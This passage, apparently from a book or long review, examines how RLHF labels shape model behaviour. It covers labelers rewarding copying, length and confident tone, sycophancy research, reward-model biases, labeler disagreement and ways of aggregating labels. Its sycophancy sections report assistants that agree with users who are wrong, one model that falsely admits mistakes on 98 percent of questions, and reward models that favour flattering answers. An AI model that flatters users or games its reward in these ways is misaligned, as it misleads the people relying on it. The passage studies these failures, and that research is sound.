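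The first three sentences of an article aren't written by a trained policy, so the labelers' preference for them can't be a product of RLHF. The preference might still have been reasonable. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own, more carefully trained labelers also preferred the opening sentences of news articles to human-written summaries, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54 for the summaries. The openings were about 50 percent longer, but they still scored 5.68 after adjusting for length.

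The researchers reread 143 of these comparisons and closely examined the 20 in which labelers had favored the opening by three points or more. In 13, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. News sites had written these summaries as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. So the labelers had good reasons for much of what looked like a shortcut in the news comparisons.

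The evidence that labelers took a shortcut is stronger for Reddit posts. Simple copying did badly with Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, but Ziegler and colleagues' labelers had preferred it to human writing 97 percent of the time. The two projects used different length limits and selected posts differently, but a reversal this large suggests that Ziegler and colleagues' labelers applied a different standard.

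The starting model also mattered. When Ziegler and colleagues first trained the model on human-written summaries and then applied RLHF with the same kind of labels, it copied whole sentences only 6 percent of the time on Reddit and 30 percent on news. This fits the formula, since the model had less copying to amplify. But reducing the copying without improving the model's paraphrasing made the summaries less truthful, and only 11 of 30 were accurate on Reddit and 20 of 30 on news. Labelers preferred the copying model to this one in 80 percent of Reddit comparisons and 74 percent of news comparisons.

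### Length

A preference for longer summaries is harder to classify as a shortcut, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues capped summaries at 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and their policies learned to write closer to that limit than the human writers had.

To estimate how much this helped, they fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. When they set the lengths equal, labelers' preference for the larger policy over the human-written summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65 percent. Length explained roughly a third of the policy's advantage over a model of the same size trained only on human-written summaries. This probably overstates the role of the shortcut, since the adjustment also removes whatever readers gained from better coverage.

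Comparisons between two summaries by the same model come closer to the 60 percent example. In pairs that Stiennon and colleagues took from their larger model before RLHF, labelers chose the longer summary 57 percent of the time. If length were the only difference, this would give a score gap of 0.28. With β at 0.05, that gap could raise the share of longer summaries from half to over 99 percent.

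### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether people miss more errors in confident answers. The researchers gave several language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. One group of workers on Prolific rated the answers from 1 to 5 for quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers themselves marked errors in a subset of 300 examples to estimate the true error rates.

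Workers found too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone. The researchers, by contrast, had found fewer in the cautious answers, perhaps because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The error counts show that tone affected what workers noticed. Assertiveness and quality ratings also had a correlation of 0.68, though this could partly reflect better answers sounding more confident. The researchers' marks are an imperfect standard because the researchers knew what they were testing for.

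These workers were paying attention. In a related experiment, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt, and workers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97 percent of the time. But they also reported more factual errors in the misplaced answers, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the details, and an attention check wouldn't exclude workers like these.

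The researchers found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's quality rating the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A policy trained on such ratings would be rewarded more for attempting an answer than for getting the facts right.

Hosking and colleagues found that workers rewarded assertive answers and overlooked more of the errors in them, so RLHF may make wrong answers more convincing. A direct test would compare the same model before and after RLHF and count how many of its wrong answers people accept. Hosking and colleagues instead compared different models, and found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a Cohere model at the same quality rating. The models also differed in size and training data, and the researchers called the evidence preliminary.

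### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, especially by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized or changed the answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent.

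Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so these tests alone couldn't show whether the feedback was responsible. The researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. Using these features, a statistical model correctly predicted the worker's choice 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

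Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of a worker's choice, though not always the top one. Workers also favored truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. But a 56 percent preference gives a score gap of 0.24, and if the model starts out evenly split and β is 0.05, the formula puts the preferred feature in more than 99 percent of outputs.

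However, agreeing with the user is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. It applied a language model grader, which matched human judgments about 92 percent of the time, to three preference datasets: Anthropic's; Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on responses; and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which labelers chose the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

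| Dataset | More agreeable response won, ties excluded | Gap when the user's factual claim was valid | Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 52% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

These results weaken the idea that people generally prefer flattery. In Anthropic's data, much of the preference for agreement came from cases in which the user's claim was valid. Chatbot Arena voters did reward agreement with bad moral claims, while Community Alignment labelers slightly penalized it. Even with good labels, a reward model could learn to favor agreement in general if many of the claims in its training data are valid.

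Shapira and colleagues suggest that datasets might differ partly because labelers who write their own prompts may share the mistaken beliefs in them and prefer responses that confirm those beliefs. The researchers conjecture that having someone else compare the responses would produce less sycophantic reward models. Anthropic's workers and Chatbot Arena's voters judged responses to their own requests, so the conjecture fits the larger overall gaps in those datasets. But the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the conjecture.

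The same researchers measured the effect in reward models. For each question on which a user held a false belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had another model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

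Even if labelers choose agreeing responses slightly more often than corrections, the reward model may not learn this bias, because reward scores reflect the strength of preferences as well as their direction. Suppose agreeing responses beat corrections 60 percent of the time in nine out of ten pairings and 1 percent of the time in the tenth. They win 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the average score gap is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09. The reward model therefore favors corrections on average, because the near-unanimous rejection in the tenth pairing outweighs the weak preference in the other nine.

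Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,300 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The models agreed inappropriately between 0.2 and 48 percent of the time. Adding a short profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the test deliberately pressures models to agree. The lowest rates show that developers can largely avoid the problem on this kind of test, but the study can't establish whether better labels or something else made the difference.

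### Biases that labelers did not supply

Some of these effects can arise without any fault in the labels. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model scored it higher 89 percent of the time, as often as a second group of people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 or 66 percent of the time (both figures are reported). The reward model had exaggerated any preference for length in the labels.

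Another error involved the question "What should I do?", which is often a sensible way to end a summary because many Reddit posts ask for advice. The researchers added this question to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time. It had apparently learned a pattern that was valid for most of the data and applied it where it didn't fit. The larger model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, so a better reward model trained on the same labels can remove some errors.

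Replacing labelers with a language model doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt never mentioned sycophancy, but the rule for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers trained copies of a small model using a judge that followed each rule, and other copies using a rule that favored the opposite value.

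After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 after 1,000. No human labeler took part in this training, so the instructions to the judge were enough to cause the drift. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but not how often developers trigger it by accident.

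When Sharma and colleagues optimized responses against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy became more common and others less common. Agreement is one of many things a reward model scores, and it can conflict with others, such as truthfulness.

### What the remedies achieved

The simplest remedy is a larger β, which limits every learned habit but also limits the improvements that developers want from RLHF.

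Better instructions and closer contact with labelers seem to have helped limit copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of each summary consisted of word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. On Reddit, RLHF no longer increased copying in their larger policy, which scored 46 percent, compared with 49 percent for the model it started from. For the smaller policy, the figure rose from 49 to 53 percent. They had also begun with a model trained on human-written summaries, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labelers alone.

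Developers can also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount λ from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest amount that stops training from increasing such agreement is

λ = β ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. Applied to the length example, the formula gives a penalty of 0.41, which exactly cancels the bonus for longer answers. This returns the trait to its rate in the starting model, but does not remove it.

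They proved that this correction changes the policy as little as possible, but did not train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To use the correction, a developer needs a program that detects agreement with false beliefs, and the policy may learn to agree in ways the program misses, such as leaving out facts that would contradict the user.

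Sharma and colleagues found a way to get more truthful answers without new labels. Before each prompt, they added a short dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, then scored the responses with the existing Claude 2 reward model. Choosing the highest-scoring response produced more truthful answers than doing so without the dialogue. The reward model had evidently learned to distinguish truthful responses from flattering ones to some extent, but gave the difference too little weight unless the user asked for the truth.

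## Disagreement as error or as information

Agreement statistics miss the errors that labelers share, and they count every difference between two labelers as a failure. Some differences are mistakes that a developer should remove, and others reflect differences in what people want from a model. The developer has to tell the two apart before deciding how to combine the labels.

### What the published rates mean

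The table lists agreement rates from early RLHF projects. The last column corrects them for chance, assuming that guessers pick each option equally often.

| Project | Task | Who was compared | Agreement rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four | Two researchers | about 60% | 0.47 |
| | Best of four, sentiment | Two labelers | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Best of four, Reddit summaries | Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 |
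| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Better of two | Two labelers | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Better of two | Labeler and researcher | 77% | 0.54 |
| WebGPT | Better of two, ties allowed | Two labelers | 73% | at most 0.46 |
| | Better of two, ties allowed | Labeler and researcher | 74% | at most 0.48 |
| InstructGPT | Ranking | Two screened labelers | 73% | 0.45 |
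| | Ranking | Two unscreened labelers | 77% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's conversation project | Better of two | Worker and researcher | 63% | 0.26 |

An agreement rate of 73 percent with two options is not directly comparable to one of 60 percent with four, because guessing alone gives 50 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second. After correcting for chance, the researchers in the two summarization projects were about equally consistent. The labelers' corrected agreement rose from at most 0.28 in the first project to 0.44 in the second.

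The projects also counted agreement differently. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either judge was indifferent, which probably removed many close calls. The WebGPT researchers kept ties, and under their half-agreement rule, two people who guessed and called a fifth of the pairs ties would agree 52 percent of the time, which would lower the corrected rate from 0.48 to 0.46. The correction for InstructGPT assumes that the published rate refers to pairs of outputs taken from the rankings.

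Ziegler and colleagues report two of their figures inconsistently. Their main text says that researchers and labelers agreed 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on Reddit summaries. Their appendix gives those figures as the rates at which pairs of labelers agreed, and says that researchers agreed with labelers 44 percent of the time on sentiment and 38 percent on summaries. The table above follows the appendix, which explains that two researchers each labeled 100 items per task that five labelers had already answered.

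The difference matters for the summaries because, if the appendix is right, labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers. We would expect this if the labelers shared a standard that the researchers did not, such as rewarding copied sentences. The evidence is weak, since the gap is 8 points and the figure for agreement between researchers and labelers has a margin of 5 points either way.

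A corrected rate of 0.46 also has no single meaning. Three imaginary groups of labelers would all produce it:

| Group | Two labelers agree | One labeler gives the same answer twice | Votes on a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessers: everyone recognizes the better output 68% of the time and otherwise guesses | 73% | 73% | 84 to 16 |
| Two camps: everyone has a firm view, and 16% want the opposite of what the rest want | 73% | 100% | 84 to 16 |
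| Toss-ups: 46% of comparisons have an obvious winner and the rest are coin flips | 73% | 73% | 100 to 0, or about 50 to 50 |

Voting works well when annotators disagree because some are guessing, since more votes make it clearer which output is better. When annotators fall into two camps with different preferences, there is no error to remove. A reward model trained on their choices would score the majority's favorite about 1.7 points higher, and a policy trained with β = 0.05 would then almost never produce what the minority wants. When some comparisons are toss-ups, extra votes on them are wasted.

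To find out whether its labelers disagree because of errors or because they hold different views, a developer needs several votes per comparison and some questions that the same person answers twice. Stiennon and colleagues usually bought one label per comparison, which leaves little data for this check.

### What crowd workers' disagreements revealed

Crowd work researchers questioned the idea of a single correct label well before RLHF became common. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty called this idea a myth and argued that disagreement can be evidence about the text and the categories as well as about the workers. For example, a sentence may be vague if careful people disagree about how to label it, and two categories may overlap if people keep disagreeing over which one applies.

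Kairam and Heer made a similar point at CSCW in 2016 using a method they called "crowd parting." Workers had marked the names of things in Wikipedia articles and tweets, and Kairam and Heer grouped those whose answers followed similar patterns. Some groups had interpreted the task in different but reasonable ways. Random errors would not produce such groups, because they would not fall in the same places. A majority vote would hide the smaller group's interpretation, and Dawid and Skene's model would record its members as error-prone.

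Discussion is another way to test whether a disagreement is an error. In a 2018 CSCW paper, Schaekermann and colleagues studied workers who talked through the items they had labeled differently. Whether they reached agreement depended partly on how divided the group had been at the start and how the discussion went. A dispute that ends when someone points out an overlooked sentence probably came from a mistake. One that continues after everyone has heard the other side's reasons is more likely to involve a vague item or a difference in values. The test is imperfect because people sometimes give in to end an argument.

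*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) made disagreement part of the labeling process:

1. Several workers label each item.
2. Where they disagree, they explain their labels.
3. Workers use the explanations to sort the disputed items into groups.
4. The requester decides how to label each group.

This saves the requester from foreseeing every borderline case in the instructions. A developer collecting preference data could do something similar. For example, if labelers kept disagreeing about whether a medical answer should open with a warning, the developer could review those comparisons together and settle them with one decision.

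These ideas have not displaced the older view of disagreement as noise. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, including 108 from CHI and 79 from CSCW. They criticize what they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which a statistical model treats a difference in perspective as a faulty reading. One finding they collect is that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. Their search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality," which favor papers that already share their concerns, so the review can't show how common the fallacy is. The papers from CHI and CSCW do show that research on disagreement continued at the conferences where crowd work research had developed.

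### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest. One response gives instructions for spraying it, and the other recommends calling a professional. Two labelers could disagree about which is better for four reasons.

| Cause | In this example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One labeler clicks the wrong button. | Retrain or filter labelers, or collect more votes. |
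| An unclear task | The instructions don't explain how to weigh helpfulness against safety. | Rewrite the instructions. |
| An ambiguous item | The user hasn't said whether the nest is in a tree or inside a wall. | Supply the missing information, or drop the item. |
| Differing values | The labelers disagree about how much risk an adult should be free to take. | Decide whose judgment should count. |

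These categories are close to those in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which is based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. The paper adds a fifth problem, called identity, which is that a label can be unsuitable because of who produced it, regardless of its content. For example, if a worker submits a choice made by a chatbot, the choice may be sensible, but it is not evidence of a human preference.

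Worker error and unclear tasks need different remedies. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated low agreement as worker error and refused to pay many workers. If the task was unclear, rejecting the work was unfair and didn't solve the problem, since the next workers would receive the same instructions.

When labelers disagree because their values differ, Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions and better-defined categories, as they do for unclear tasks. This works if the developer has a standard in mind. Telling labelers to prefer the safer response will make them more consistent, but it will also hide how many of them would have chosen the other one.

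Ambiguous items also need different treatment in preference data. A requester who is sorting photographs can discard a blurred one, but people do send chatbots vague questions. If a developer drops every ambiguous prompt, the policy isn't trained on them. It might be better to keep the prompt and include a response that asks a clarifying question, such as where the nest is, in the comparison.

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers read summaries of a Reddit post and write down what they took them to mean before seeing the post itself. Someone who has already read the post can fill gaps in a summary without noticing, so this order exposed ambiguities in the summaries themselves that would otherwise have been easy to miss.

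Asking the same person the same question again can help separate random answers from stable opinions, but researchers rarely do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported such a check. One of their interviewees, who had worked on several annotation projects, said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Their interviewees often aimed for high agreement even when they doubted it was the best measure of quality, in part because others expected to see it.

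Asking labelers the same question again can't distinguish every cause of disagreement. If one labeler always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will repeat their own answers next month. Their disagreement will then look just like a difference in values, even though it comes from an unclear instruction. To tell which it is, the developer has to ask them what they thought the word meant.

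In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted disagreements in two preference datasets into four broad classes by cause: underspecified tasks, differences over style, differences over when a model should refuse, and annotation errors. Most of the disagreements were not errors. They also found that ordinary reward models failed to distinguish outputs that everyone preferred from outputs that only a majority preferred. In principle, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a smaller score gap when opinion is divided, but a reward model can learn this only if its training data and features show which comparisons are divisive.

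### Choices that reflect no prior preference

The two camps in the imaginary example know what they want, but some labelers may have had no opinion until somebody asked for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before working out how to combine them.

Their argument draws on survey research going back to the 1960s. The political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. For example, more people choose a treatment when it is described as having a 90 percent survival rate than when the same treatment is described as having a 10 percent mortality rate.

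Ghafouri and colleagues sort labelers' answers into four types:

- In a non-attitude, the person has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot, and it may change with the wording or the context.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as a confusing question or a careless reading.
- A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

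They looked for these types in two datasets. PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024, contains ratings of chatbot responses from 1,500 people in 75 countries. PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Both use scales that run to 100.

In PRISM, the researchers found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two very similar exchanges. In about 20 percent of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call the first example a non-attitude, since a greeting offers little to have an opinion about. They call the second a constructed preference, since a neutral answer can seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

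They classified 44 such cases in which the exchanges were identical:

| Type | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | 2% |

The researchers chose the 44 cases because the ratings differed, so the table doesn't mean that 57 percent of all PRISM ratings are empty. They also assigned the types largely from the content and the scores, without asking the raters why they had changed their minds. A person who rated a greeting 10 may have been annoyed by a dull reply, which is a kind of preference.

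The rating format may also explain part of the inconsistency, since people who score outputs inconsistently can still choose consistently between two of them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. They worry more about questions of harm, politics and emotional support.

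PluriHarms compared each person's harm ratings of prompts that had nearly the same meaning. In about 17 percent of these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The wording differs slightly, but it is hard to see how one request could be as harmful as possible and the other harmless.

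More consistent raters rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13 points. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biased the ratings toward leniency rather than adding neutral noise.

Another possible explanation is that a person who gives nearly every prompt 100 will be both severe and consistent, because the scale leaves no room for the ratings to vary. Filtering by consistency would then favor severe raters without making the judgments any more genuine. Before removing inconsistent labelers, a developer should check whether the filter also changes the range of opinion in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

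Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't screen such people out in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that a statistical model built to absorb the noise, even one with more parameters, would still need to treat an answer with no information differently from one that depends on the wording.

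Testing every label would cost too much, but a developer could have people repeat a small share of their comparisons after a few weeks, with the order of the outputs swapped and a few of the questions reworded. If people often change their answers on one kind of prompt, more labels of that kind will mostly reflect the circumstances in which people answered.

### Prompts with several acceptable answers

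A comparison can also make people appear to disagree when they would accept either output, because it forces them to choose one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963, so a labeler who picks 1957 doesn't necessarily think 1963 is wrong.

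In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts, most of them about matters on which cultures or regions might differ. Each prompt had three responses and was shown to three participants, who could each accept any number of the responses. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority. A method that kept only the most accepted response would have discarded others that a majority had also accepted.

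This figure alone can't show whether a society has several valid perspectives or the participants simply accept most things. They accepted 65 percent of all the responses, and if each decision had been an independent random draw at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some of them defended a discarded response on coherent local or practical grounds.

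Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. Such a model would keep some of the information by giving two equally popular responses similar scores. The policy could then still produce both, unless β was so small that a slight difference in score led it to produce only one. Asking whether each output is acceptable, as well as which is better, would let a developer recognize cases where both are acceptable.

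### Whose judgments are in the data

If labelers have different values, the choice of labelers partly determines what the model learns. The early projects published little about who their labelers were. Stiennon and colleagues ran a voluntary survey, and 21 people answered:

| Characteristic | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| American | 45% |
| Filipino | 30% |
| White | 43% |
| Women | 62% |
| Aged 60 or over | 0% |
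| Undergraduate degree or higher | about 85% |

This mattered less for summaries of Reddit posts than it would for political or medical advice. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that, for tasks where people might disagree about the right behavior, the labelers should include members of the groups the model will affect.

A list of participants can also exaggerate the range of views in the data. WebGPT had 56 contractors, but five of them supplied about half of the work. Even if the other 51 contributed equally, an average over the data would be only about as broad as an average over 18 people who each did the same amount of work.

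A developer's choice of whom to recruit can be enough to determine the majority answer. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the privileges the country gives to Malays and other indigenous groups. Nationally, 49 percent favored keeping the privileges and 48 percent favored equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73 percent favored the privileges, while 65 percent of respondents in East Malaysia favored equal treatment. A developer who recruited mostly from either group would find a clear preference, even though the country was almost evenly divided.

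PRISM addresses part of this problem by recruiting widely and recording who gave each rating. DICES, a dataset published in 2023, contains many people's safety ratings of each chatbot conversation and records the raters' backgrounds, so researchers can compare ratings across groups. They can't do this with ordinary preference data, which has one label per comparison and no record of the labeler.

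Broader recruitment won't help a minority much if the developer combines all the labels by majority vote. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the population and the developer hires 10 percent of the labelers from it. If the other labelers all agree on a question, they outvote the group, and the result is the same as if none of its members had been hired.

### Juries and separate reward models

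*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes to make the choice of people explicit. The researchers built classifiers for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. Their system works in three steps:

1. It learns from individual labels, so that it can predict how each worker in the dataset would label a new comment.
2. The person using the classifier specifies a jury, for instance one with more members of the groups that online harassment often targets.
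3. The system draws workers who fit the description, predicts their labels, and returns the jury's decision along with any dissent.

In a trial, the juries that practitioners designed changed 14 percent of the classifications. Gordon and colleagues don't claim that any jury is the correct one. They write that "we have to make a choice" because no classifier can satisfy everyone.

The jurors' votes are predictions, which may be poor for workers who labeled only a few comments. The system could then rely on what other members of the same group tend to say, which would treat the group as more uniform than it is. The method also gives the person who picks the jury a lot of power, although it makes the choice visible to others.

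Other researchers have applied related ideas to preference data. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates separate rewards for groups with different preferences and trains the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) give more weight in training to groups whose preferences the model fits badly. A small example shows how such a rule differs from averaging. Suppose 80 percent of people belong to group X and 20 percent to group Y:

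| Response | Score for group X | Score for group Y | Weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Averaging picks A, which group Y strongly dislikes. Maximizing the lowest score picks C, which scores 0.1 points higher than B with group Y but 0.9 points lower with group X. Many people would choose B, which neither rule picks.

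Finding the lowest score also requires comparing scores between groups, which preference data alone can't support. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to all of one group's scores leaves every prediction unchanged. If the developer adds 2 to group Y's scores, group X has the lower score for both B and C, and the rule now picks B. The developer therefore needs a reason from outside the preference data for putting the two groups' scores on the same scale, such as a reference response that both groups find equally acceptable.

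A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single number, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024). The developer can then see which outputs are divisive and treat them more cautiously than outputs with the same average score but little disagreement. The method doesn't require dividing people into groups in advance, but it doesn't settle which of two divisive outputs the policy should produce.

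A developer could sometimes avoid choosing one answer for everyone by letting users pick a style or a set of values. This works for questions such as how formal a reply should be. It works less well when a response affects someone other than the user, such as the target of an insult, who has no say in the user's settings.

### When averaging is defensible

Whether to average labels depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to examine. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning the developer has agreed to be guided by their decision because they represent the public.

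| Role | Suitable labelers | What disagreement means | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who can apply the developer's standard | Someone has misapplied it | Majority vote, which the developer can overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Someone is wrong | Usually a majority vote |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The community is divided | Keep the share who hold each view |
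| Authority | A random or representative sample | People need a fair way to decide | Majority vote or another rule, with reasons |

Gold questions written by the developer favor labelers who share the developer's opinions. That suits extension, in which labelers apply the developer's judgment, but it defeats the purpose of a survey of public opinion, because it removes people for disagreeing with the developer. Similarly, high agreement is a good sign when labelers are applying one standard or identifying facts, but a poor target when the aim is to find out how divided people are.

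By these criteria, Coyne counts OpenAI's summarization and InstructGPT projects as extension. The InstructGPT researchers openly wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences." Coyne counts Anthropic's conversation project as evidence, since the workers applied their own ideas of helpfulness and the researchers hoped to benefit from a variety of opinions.

Jury learning is Coyne's main example of authority, but it does not fully meet Coyne's requirements that the labelers be representative and that the developer accept their decision. In jury learning, the practitioner chooses the jurors and can choose again after seeing the result. A developer who did that would keep most of the authority.

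Real projects often mix the roles. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose idea of harm to apply. One labeler could answer as OpenAI would, another from personal conviction, and a third as most people might. Coyne suspects that this ambiguity contributes to low agreement. That is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that gives similar labelers the same comparisons and varies only whose judgment they are asked to represent.

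A single standard is reasonable for many questions. A company is responsible for what its product does and has an interest in how the product addresses people, so it can decide without a vote that its model should write plainly. Labelers who prefer a chattier style aren't wrong, but the company can reasonably ask them to set that preference aside while they work.

Consistency also matters to users. Suppose half of a company's labelers think a model should answer questions about lock picking and half think it should refuse. Pooling their choices gives the two responses equal scores. The trained model will then do whatever the starting model tended to do, or react to an irrelevant feature such as the length of the question. Consistently answering or consistently refusing would be easier for users to understand and for critics to challenge.

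Another reason is accountability, since a developer who sets the standard can't easily blame the labelers for the result. Coyne warns of the opposite case, in which a company says its model reflects human preferences even though the company selects, trains and overrules the people who supply them. That claim makes the company seem less responsible than it is.

The case is weaker when the standard affects many people who had no part in choosing it. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. The election had a winner, but deciding which political questions a widely used model will answer is also an exercise of power, and Coyne thinks the public should have a binding say in it. This is an objection to the developer choosing alone, not to having a single standard, since a public body could also adopt one rule for everyone.

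Coyne therefore recommends splitting judgments by subject instead of collecting one overall preference. The developer would set the tone, people who know medicine would check dosages, and a representative sample would show what a community finds offensive. Each kind of judgment would have its own labelers, instructions and way of combining answers. This would cost more, and the results would still have to be combined into a single response. Someone would have to decide how much offense to accept for the sake of accuracy, and Coyne acknowledges that this raises the same question of whose judgment should count.

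## Payment and incentives for careful work

A labeler who can judge an answer well may not take the time to do it. Requesters hoped that better pay would make workers more careful, but early experiments gave conflicting results. Most of these experiments used tasks with known answers, so researchers could measure whether better pay improved the work.

### Experiments on pay and quality

In a 2009 study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, online workers put shuffled traffic camera images, taken two seconds apart, back in order. Watts told The Penn Gazette that this was "actually quite difficult" when traffic moved slowly. The researchers assigned each worker a pay level and a difficulty level. Better-paid workers did more of the task but were no more accurate. In a survey afterwards, those who had earned more named a higher amount as fair pay. Workers at every pay level may therefore have felt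 underpaid, which would have given the better-paid ones little extra reason to be careful.

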